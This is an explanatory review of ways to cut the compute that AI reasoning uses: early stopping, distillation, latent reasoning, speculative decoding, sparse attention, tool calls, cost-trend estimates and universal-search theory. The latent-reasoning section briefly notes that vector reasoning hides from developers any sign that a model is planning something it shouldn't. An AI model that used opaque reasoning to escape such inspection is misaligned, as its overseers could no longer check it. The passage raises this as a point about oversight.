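Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example with Qwen3-32B, an open model. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers along the way were:

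| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, so stopping at 512 tokens would have saved half the work. But finding that point without knowing the answer is hard. A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would stop at 128 tokens and return 99, which is Allen's age now. Requiring three in a row would move the stop to 1,024 tokens, which would save fewer than ten tokens after counting the tokens used to generate seven provisional answers.

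Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to stop reasoning, based on the provisional answers and their probabilities. They compared it with a fixed token limit for every question. Both methods had to keep the share of questions answered wrongly because of early stopping below a chosen target. Across 15 combinations of model and test, the classifier saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. With the target set at 5%, Qwen3-32B saved 50.6% on school arithmetic with the classifier and 33.6% with the fixed limit, but on MMLU-Pro the fixed limit saved 14 percentage points more than the classifier. On the mathematics tests, Qwen3 models were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate with the classifier than with full reasoning.

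These settings also don't transfer well. When Dong and colleagues tuned a stopping policy on one test and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases. Retuning it on the new test fixed the problem, but that requires questions with known answers.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an audit of ten stopping methods on five open models. It counts the tokens spent on deciding when to stop as well as those spent on reasoning. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b was right 82.4% of the time with full reasoning and 77.3% with DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. A policy that knew the right answers and picked the shortest sufficient budget for each question would have scored 89.4%. That score is inflated because the policy gets several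 chances at each question, but most methods were also far from that policy in token use.

Programming was harder still. A provisional program is about 600 tokens long, so generating one repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and its opening lines are mostly imports and function names that show little about whether the solution works. DEER reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on programming problems from 53.0% to 44.5%. Models also sometimes kept reasoning in the answer after the software had ended the chain, which offsets some of the saving.

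Another approach is to choose how much effort to spend on a question before the long reasoning begins. Lee and colleagues did this by using a perfect checker to decide which quick answers needed more work. If a quick attempt takes 1,000 tokens and solves 80% of questions, and the rest need another 10,000 tokens, the average is 3,000 tokens per question. A real checker makes mistakes, and if it wrongly accepts a quarter of the failed quick attempts, accuracy drops by five percentage points.

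### Doing the work once

Early stopping and length penalties shorten the reasoning on each question. *Amortisation* means doing work once, during training or by storing results, so that later answers need less computation. A chess player who recognises a good move at a glance similarly relies on earlier study.

Board games allow a clean measurement of how computation spent on training can replace computation spent on search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method. At each move, a tree search improves on the network's first choice, and training adjusts the network's weights to predict the improved choice. The next search therefore starts from a stronger network.

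Jones then varied the size of the search that the trained networks used during play. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in test-time compute at the same strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. He had expected a given gain in strength to take less compute at test time than in training. His explanation for the trade-off is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

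More training therefore reduces total compute only if the system plays enough. Let *T* be the training compute and *A* the compute for all the play that follows. Raising *T* tenfold adds 9*T* and saves 14*A*/15, so the total falls when *A* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. If the same tradeoff holds at every scale in between, the total is smallest when training takes about 1.2 times as much compute as all the play. That ratio may not hold for language models, because Hex has perfect rules and unlimited practice games, while a language model's users ask about things that its developer never trained it on.

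*Distillation* reuses earlier computation by training one language model on the outputs of another model or of a longer search. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent work. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to give each token a probability closer to the specialists'. Users of the final model get much of what the specialists learned without running several models or repeating the specialists' reinforcement learning.

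Giving a model stored written advice requires no training. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models solve 93,000 mathematics problems, and a separate model summarised each solution as a short card describing when a method applies, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. For a new problem, the system finds the most relevant card by keyword search and adds it to the prompt.

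| Model and task | Tokens without cards | Tokens with cards | Change in accuracy | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed, mathematics | 3,453 | 1,411 | −0.2 points | −53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mathematics | 7,490 | 6,106 | +0.7 points | −17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | 20,206 | 17,072 | −0.3 points | −14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, programming | 5,080 | 5,177 | +4.1 points | +4.8% |

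The Doubao result is by far the best of these. The token counts leave out the work of building the library. If each of the 93,000 source problems took 3,453 tokens, solving them all took about 321 million. At 2,042 tokens saved per question, it would take about 157,000 questions to save that many, and more once the summaries are counted. The test problems also came from the same collection as the source problems, and a stored skill saves most when the next problem resembles the earlier ones. With cards from a separate set of competition problems, four of five models saved between 5% and 18% of their tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash used 9% more.

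Training data can also teach a model to be brief from the start. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes how the company trained models to answer questions about images, using data it had selected for short, correct answers. Its 4-billion-parameter model used 0.41 × 10¹² FLOP per correct answer and had an accuracy of 69.1%. Qwen3.5-4B used 14.58 × 10¹² FLOP, about 35 times as much, and had an accuracy of 70.4%.

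The factor of 35 comes from comparing a model that answers in about 30 tokens with the most verbose model of its size, which reasons at length. The fairer comparison is with models that DatologyAI trained in the same way on unselected data. In that comparison, selecting the data reduced computation per correct answer by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 and raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. DatologyAI, which sells data selection, ran the study itself. It also found that the concise model and the reasoning model each solved questions the other missed, so the concise model had not simply absorbed the other's reasoning.

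### How many reuses repay the training

The number of reuses needed to repay a distillation is its total compute divided by the saving per problem:

$$n=\frac{C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{training}}}{c_{\text{before}}-c_{\text{after}}}$$

A model with 100 billion active parameters might solve a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and a perfect verifier checks the results, each solution takes a million tokens on average, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Solving 1,000 of these problems by search then takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the model for ten passes over the 1,000 successful attempts uses 100 million tokens, which takes another 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

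Suppose the training raises the success rate to 10%. Each new problem then takes 100,000 tokens instead of a million, which saves 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the savings equal the compute used for distillation after about 1,440 further problems. If the first 1,000 were real questions that users needed answered anyway, only the training counts as extra compute, and the break-even point falls to about 330 problems.

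If, however, the model was already reliable and the training only shortens its answers from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, each answer saves 10¹⁵ FLOP, and it takes 60,000 reuses to save as much compute as the training alone used. Distillation therefore makes up for the compute it uses fastest on problems that are both hard and common. It never does so for a problem that comes up once, unless the method helps with other problems.

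### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

At each step of a written chain of reasoning, the model reduces an internal vector (a list of thousands of numbers) to a single token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. *Latent reasoning* keeps intermediate results as vectors, so the model doesn't use computation on wording. Coconut, one of the methods in Alomrani and colleagues' survey, feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input, in place of a token.

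*Recurrent-depth* models, the looped designs that Tomlinson and colleagues mention, can repeat their layers more often for hard steps than for easy ones, without adding to the text that later tokens must attend to. But if the repeated layers hold 80% of the weights, eight rounds take 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.6 times as much computation as one pass, so those eight rounds save computation only if they replace more than 6.6 written tokens.

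*Selective Latent Thinking* cites the failure of its length penalty, which cut accuracy to 35.6%, as a reason to compress reasoning chains into vectors instead. The argument is weak because a gentler penalty on longer chains has worked well elsewhere.

The main disadvantage of latent reasoning is that people can't read the vectors. A developer can search a written chain for a wrong step, or for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but it is far easier to inspect than a list of numbers. To check latent reasoning, a developer would need a tool to translate it and would have to trust the translation.

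### Making each token cheaper

To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. With few users, this takes longer than the arithmetic. *Speculative decoding* reads the main model's weights less often. A faster draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the proposed tokens up to the first rejection and adds one token from the main model. The checking rule leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

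If the main model accepts each guess with probability *a* and the draft has *k* tokens, one pass yields on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4 that is 3.4, so the main model needs less than a third as many passes. But it has processed five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, which is about 1.5 times the arithmetic, and the draft model's work comes on top. Speculative decoding saves time and memory traffic, and it usually increases FLOP.

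A model can also produce its own draft. In long chains of reasoning, reading stored text for attention becomes the bottleneck, so *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) uses the same weights for drafting but limits the draft's attention to the most relevant earlier tokens.

*Sparse attention* applies a similar restriction to the model itself. *DeepSeek-V4* merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the resulting entries. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored text, although it has more active parameters. The arithmetic estimate gives less weight to low-precision operations.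 The saving is much smaller for short texts, where attention was never the largest part of the computation.

Mixture-of-experts models use *sparse activation*, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, about 3%. Using them all would take about 33 times as much arithmetic per token. The smaller V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion, came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it was allowed more tokens for thinking, but those extra tokens offset part of the computation saved per token. It also did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

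### Handing exact work to code and solvers

Programs can multiply large numbers exactly, as well as count long lists, with very little computation. To multiply two 20-digit numbers without a tool, a model has to work through about 400 products of digits. If that takes 1,000 tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A call to a calculator might take 50 tokens, or 10¹³ FLOP, and the multiplication itself adds a negligible amount. The call uses a twentieth of the compute and returns an exact result, so it is one of the few ways to save compute that usually improve accuracy as well.

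The same approach works for search as well as arithmetic. For a timetable or a grid puzzle, the model can write down the rules and have a constraint solver look for an arrangement that satisfies them, so the model doesn't have to write out each dead end. In hard cases, the solver's search time can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

As with the list, copying the input into the tool call can use up most of the saving. At 20 tokens per statement, translating a CogniLoad puzzle with 250 statements into code would take 5,000 tokens, while o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens per puzzle without tools. And if the translation contains a mistake, the tool will solve the wrong problem exactly, much as Lean can confirm a proof that differs from the one on paper.

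### Why the savings do not simply multiply

The total computation for an answer is the number of tokens times the computation per token. As DatologyAI points out, a model half the size that writes half as many tokens uses a quarter of the FLOP. But changing one factor often changes the other, so separate savings can't always be multiplied this way.

Methods that shorten the chain remove some of the same tokens, so multiplying their separate effects can overstate the combined saving. Suppose a 10,000-token chain contains 6,000 unnecessary tokens, and that length-penalised training alone would remove 5,000 of them and early stopping alone 4,000. Multiplying the remaining shares (50% and 60%) predicts a chain of 3,000 tokens, but the chain can't go below 4,000 without losing useful reasoning.

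Shorter chains also reduce what sparse attention can save. Suppose attention takes as much computation as the weights over a full chain, and sparse attention cuts attention's computation to a tenth. That alone lowers the total to 55%. Halving the chain's length alone lowers it to 37.5%, because attention per token halves too. Doing both lowers the total to 26%, rather than the 21% found by multiplying the two percentages, because attention is a smaller share of the computation in a shorter chain.

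Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits reduces the data read per token, but it can also make the model generate more tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with its weights rounded from 16 bits to 3, which cuts the weight data the chip reads per token by a factor of 5.3. The average response grew from 11,200 tokens to 15,000, and accuracy fell from 48.5% to 37.8%, so the weight data read per correct answer fell by a factor of only about 3.1. Discouraging the model from using words that signal overthinking cut the average response to 11,800 tokens and recovered about two percentage points of accuracy.

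Some methods also interfere with each other. Speculative decoding is efficient because the main model checks several tokens against the same stored text, but sparse attention may choose different entries for each token (*SSV*, 2026). *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in which a draft branches into several possible continuations and the merged entries have to stay consistent with each branch. Engineers can solve such problems, but turning on both features is not enough. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a model declares in advance which parts of the text it will read. This method should combine well with speculative decoding, but on a DeepSeek model that already had sparse attention, longer responses outweighed the savings.

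Several of the largest reductions in compute per problem come from using compute earlier. The distilled model in the worked example solves each problem with a tenth of the tokens, so a benchmark that counted only the compute used to answer would show a tenfold gain. But when the search and training are included, the distilled model uses more compute over its first 1,000 problems than the model it replaced.

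## How fast the cost of a given result has fallen

If developers keep finding ways to save computation, the price of a given result should fall over time. The record for language models is the most direct evidence on whether large efficiency gains are achievable, but it covers only about three years and consists mostly of prices, which also depend on chips, competition and what developers choose to train for.

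### The price of one puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% in December 2024 at its cheaper setting, which cost $200 per puzzle. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle at a higher setting, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

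By mid-2025 the commercial version of o3 cost $0.50 per puzzle, 400 times less than o3-preview, but it scored 15 points lower. By early 2026, roughly fifteen months after o3-preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle in ARC Prize's tests. That is a much better score than o3-preview's at about 385 times lower cost. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it fell more than a hundredfold per year.

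This rate is a poor guide to other tasks. OpenAI was trying to set a record with o3-preview, and part of the $200 probably paid for several attempts at each puzzle. Developers then had more than a year to train models on puzzles of the same kind. The rate also depends heavily on which models are compared. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 table, two Google models on sale at the same time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored about 33%, but Pro cost $0.569 per puzzle and Flash cost $0.037, a 15-fold difference.

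### Estimates across many models

Gundlach and colleagues reduced this problem by using many models. They took the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the equation

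$$\ln(\text{cost})=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\beta_2 t$$

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *t* the time in years. The term with *s* accounts for differences in score, so β₂ measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. If β₂ is −2, the cost falls by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, each year.

The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and by a factor of 11.7 a year on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but this came from only 13 data points and is too uncertain to rule out a rise in cost. The rate also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

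Earlier estimates were much higher. Epoch AI had found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, and by a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4 on science questions. But it measured the price per token, and newer models write more tokens. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, average output length grew about 2.2 times a year for models without reasoning training and 5 times a year for reasoning models. If the price per token falls tenfold while answers get five times longer, the price per answer only halves. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier estimate ignored this and was probably unusually vulnerable to models being trained on the benchmarks.

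In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that the cost of a given result has fallen 13-fold a year. In the underlying study, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. The estimate therefore includes savings from getting the same result with less effort from the same model.

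Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead of its cheapest edge. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability number θ for each of 782 models, and fitted

$$\ln p=\alpha+\beta\theta+\delta_t$$

to the listed prices per token, *p*. The term δ<sub>t</sub> is the same for every model on sale in month *t*, so its movement shows how the price of a fixed capability changes. From January 2025 to July 2026 that price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%.

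Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Developers cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year. Half of the fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
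| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Benchmark score; price per token | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score; cost of the whole benchmark | 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Level of performance; cheapest route to it | 13 times |
| Zhu | Estimated capability; price per token across the market | 1.7 times |

The last two rows differ widely, but both can be right, because buyers who only want the cheapest adequate model see prices fall faster than the market average. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, not just those at the frontier of score and cost, their estimates dropped from 5.3 to 3.8 and from 11.7 to 7.0. Zhu's period also includes the months of 2026 when prices were flat, and his prices per token don't capture any saving from shorter answers. Even so, among models in his data above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token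 fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is slower than the other studies would suggest.

The cost of a completed task would be a better measure than the price of a token, but Zhu could not establish its trend. He estimates that the logarithm of the price rose by 0.31 a year when he pools the months from April 2025, rose by 0.79 with one shorter window and fell by 0.48 with another. All three intervals include zero. The token counts date from July or August 2026, and he had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in earlier months. In November he withdrew the per-task result of his first version. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, so he can't use them to refute the figure of 13 either.

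### Separating software from everything else

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost came from better software by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing the overall rate of decline by the rate for open models gives a rough factor for the effect of competition. Dividing the open-model rate by the rate of hardware improvement then gives a factor for the effect of software.

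| Factor per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Software (the remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The factors in each column multiply to the total. The two software estimates are close, but each has a wide margin of error. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Without the restriction to frontier models, the estimate for open models is 0.85, which would mean the software got slightly worse, though its interval includes modest improvement.

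The split also depends on its assumptions. If closed developers made faster technical progress than open ones, the method would attribute part of that progress to competition. The share assigned to hardware may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, but running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's chip capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6 times. These figures are totals, not prices, but they suggest that newer chips suit this work better than their arithmetic speed implies. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore come from better memory and faster connections between chips.

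Other researchers have nevertheless used a figure of about three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it half the weight in an average of four measures of progress, and notes that it is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) combine it with hardware gains of about 1.5 times a year and conclude that the compute cost of running a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. They attribute the rest of the fall in prices to competition and cheaper ways of serving users.

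"Software" here includes everything except hardware and competition, such as better training data, distillation and more efficient decoding. The threefold gain doesn't count the compute used in training, so part of it may come from developers using more compute in training to reduce the amount needed for answering.

In May 2026, Epoch AI predicted a chip shortage, which would also raise the price of the most capable models without increasing the computation a task needs.

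### Training on the benchmark

In all these estimates, two models count as equally good if their benchmark scores match. If a cheap new model matches an older one only because its training data included test questions, the price of the ability will seem to have fallen when it hasn't.

Zhu tried to find out how much this matters. Ten older benchmarks link the early and late models in his capability scale. He could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Six showed such signs, so he rebuilt the scale without them and recalculated the price index.

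The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them did. In the version that takes each capability estimate at face value, the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. In his main version, which allows for errors in those estimates, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. Models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the questions, so the result doesn't prove leakage. But it is a good reason to treat high estimates with caution when they come from a few old benchmarks, as they do in most of the threshold studies.

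### Whether high costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models bring a lasting rise in the cost of using AI. As Epoch AI summarises his case in its reply, reinforcement learning mainly helps a model make good use of longer chains of thought, so users must pay for those longer chains to get most of the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for the reasoning on every question.

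Ord supported this with the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. In one, about 100 times more compute per answer raised the score on AIME from around 20% to around 80%. In the other, about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so on a logarithmic scale the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. By this reckoning, training would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in compute per answer.

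Epoch AI accepts much of the first point. Harder tasks often take more steps, and more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to pack many more steps into each token. Epoch AI is less convinced by the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the graphs have few data points. The slope also depends on the training method. In a comparison at much smaller scale, one method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as another's.

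Its main objection is that the cost of any particular ability doesn't stay high. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score at low effort with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers typical, an ability that costs $50,000 to use at first would cost $500 two years later.

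Epoch AI acknowledges that the decline in cost may slow. Models below a certain size probably can't act as capable agents, however well they are trained, and small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

Both sides can be right because they are talking about different costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but an improvement needs 100 times more computation, the best result costs ten times as much. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but spending explained much less of the progress on the mathematics and software tests.

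Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that the cost of a model's work should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model charges $5 for a task that takes a person one hour and $50 for a task that takes ten. If people earn $50 an hour, the model costs a tenth of the human price in both cases. Ord's concern applies when that fraction rises, not merely when longer tasks cost more, because a rising fraction means the model is approaching the point where hiring a person would be cheaper.

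The cost of a fixed task is the more relevant of the two to how efficient AI can become. At the frontier, it fell severalfold a year between 2024 and 2025, and software accounts for the largest part of that fall, according to the best available estimate. But this cost can be measured only for tasks that models can already do, so it can't be used to tell how much computation it will take to solve a much harder task for the first time.

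### The longer record in chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with chips built for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring Hardware Overhang*, estimated that a modern version of Stockfish, a free chess program, would play at the same level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. He estimated that better programs had reduced the computation needed by a factor of roughly 100. He also found that programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines, so some later software improvements were useful only because hardware had improved first.

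In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish evaluates moves. They trained it on about 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, taken from positions in 10 million games. During a game, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching through any continuations. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

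This is large-scale amortisation. The network is weaker than Stockfish, so its stored knowledge replaced most, but not all, of the search.

Chess is an unusually favourable case. Like Hex, it has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice games. Its endgame tables show whether a move was perfect, so in those positions programmers can measure how far a program falls short of perfect play. Most of the work people give to language models has no exact simulator and no such table. The hundredfold gain in chess is good evidence that the first programs to match the best human players used far more computation than they needed. It is much weaker evidence about how much computation language models can still save, because their tasks keep changing and nobody knows what perfect performance on them would look like.

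## What an optimal problem solver would be in theory

An endgame table gives perfect play for a small part of chess. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of a perfect solver for problems in general, which differ in what they optimise. Universal search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor, on any problem whose solutions a program can check. AIXI earns the highest expected reward with unlimited computation. A bounded-optimal program is the best one that a particular machine can run. Many of the theorems about these ideals hold only for sufficiently large problems or leave out constants, which can be so large that the guarantee has no practical value on a real computer.

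### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, give the standard definition for a fixed general-purpose computer *U*:

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the computer always knows where a program ends.

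A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

Switching to another computer or programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. If a 10,000-bit program lets computer *A* run anything written for computer *B*, a string's complexity on *A* is at most 10,000 bits greater than on *B*. That difference is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but very large for one with a complexity of 100 bits.

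No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can still find upper limits, because a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it.

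Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so Sunehag's framework measures depth separately. A useful definition of an optimal solver has to account for both program length and running time.

### Universal search

Leonid Levin combined the two in 1973 with *universal search*. The method needs a verifier but no other knowledge of the problem:

1. Work in rounds, with a budget of 2<sup>*i*</sup> steps in round *i*, so that the budget doubles each time.
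2. In round *i*, run every program of length ℓ, up to *i* bits, for 2<sup>*i*−ℓ</sup> steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's time. Because no program is the beginning of another, the total never exceeds the round's budget.
3. Whenever a program stops, check its output with the verifier, and count the check as part of that program's time.
4. Return the first answer that passes. If none passes, start the next round.

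Programs that run forever don't stall the search, because each gets only its share of the time. Suppose a 10-bit program would solve the problem in a million steps. It first gets that much time in round 30, which has a budget of about 1.07 billion steps. The earlier rounds together use about the same amount, so the search takes at most about 2.1 billion steps.

Achille and Soatto give the general bound as

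$$T_U(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x)$$

where *T*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) is the time universal search takes on problem *x*, *A* is any program that solves it, and *T*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the time *A* takes. (The schedule above can add a further factor of up to four.) The bound holds for every solver at once, including ones nobody has discovered. The factor 2<sup>ℓ(*A*)</sup> also stays the same however large the problem gets. If the best solver's time grows with the square of the problem's size, so does the search's.

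That factor can make the search impractical. For a 100-bit solver, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the solver takes a microsecond to run, the search could take 4 × 10¹⁶ years, about three million times the age of the universe. If relevant prior knowledge supplied 60 of the 100 bits, the factor would fall to 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², and the search would take at most 13 days.

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A program of one kilobyte has 8,000 bits, which makes the factor about 10²⁴⁰⁸. A computer that could run 10³⁰ steps would have more than 200,000 times the FLOP in V4.1-Flash's main training run. Even so, it could be sure of finding a solver that runs for 10¹² steps only if the solver had fewer than about 60 bits. Universal search is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, but that factor is so large that nobody could use it on a problem that needs a program of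 ordinary length.

### How learning shortens the search

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, pointed out in the 1980s that experience could supply some of the missing bits. Suppose a useful routine takes 500 bits to write out. If it is stored in a library of 1,024 routines, a new program can call it with a ten-bit number, which makes the program 490 bits shorter.

A trained system can give every program *A* a probability *m*(*A*) that is higher for programs resembling past successes. In Achille and Soatto's version of universal search, the factor 2<sup>ℓ(*A*)</sup> then becomes 1/*m*(*A*), multiplied by a constant for running one system inside another. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, so if a language model proposes the right program once in a trillion tries, 1/*m*(*A*) is a trillion.

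Achille and Soatto express the most that training data can help as a theorem they call "information is speed":

$$\log_2(\text{greatest speed-up}) = I(h:D) = K(h)-K(h\mid D)$$

Here *h* is the solution, *D* is the data, and *K*(*h* | *D*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the solution given the data. *I*(*h* : *D*) is the *algorithmic information* that the solution and the data share. The second equality leaves out small logarithmic terms. If a solution takes 100 bits to specify from scratch and 40 bits with the data, the two share 60 bits, and the greatest speed-up is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, which is the ratio of the factors of 10³⁰ and 10¹² above.

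They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. If a 50-bit program could generate them all, learning couldn't speed up a solver by more than a factor of 2⁵⁰. The limit is higher in a more complicated world, where a solver has more to learn.

These results assume that the solver has a verifier. Achille and Soatto concede that this is a narrow setting, because in most real problems the solver also has to learn what counts as a good answer. For example, no program can certify that an essay is persuasive.

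The results also depend on an unusual measure of time. A program that searches for a 30-bit password could guess the first ten bits at random and try every value of the other 20. It would finish in about a million steps if the guess was right, but only one in 1,024 guesses would be. To avoid counting luck as speed, Achille and Soatto divide the number of steps in a successful run by the probability of that run. They call the result *proper time*. In this example, it is 2³⁰ steps however many bits the program guesses.

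Proper time suits a password with one route to the answer better than it suits a language model. If a model gives each token of a 10,000-token chain a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Its proper time is absurdly long, although the model may solve the problem on most attempts through one of countless other chains. For such cases, Achille and Soatto offer the measure

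$$\tau^*=\min_t \frac{t}{F(t)}$$

where *F*(*t*) is the chance of reaching any right answer within *t* steps, and they write that their results carry over to it. Suppose a model succeeds within 5,000 tokens on 50% of attempts and within 20,000 on 60%. Restarting after 5,000 tokens gives 10,000 tokens per success, while restarting after 20,000 gives about 33,000. A system that doesn't know the best time to restart can follow a standard schedule of restarts and lose only a logarithmic factor.

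The theorem gives the most that an ideal solver could gain from the data. It doesn't show that ordinary training achieves that gain. Nobody can calculate the shared information for a real training set, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The speed-up is also measured against a search that starts with no knowledge, so a 10¹⁸-fold speed-up would not mean that today's models could become 10¹⁸ times faster.

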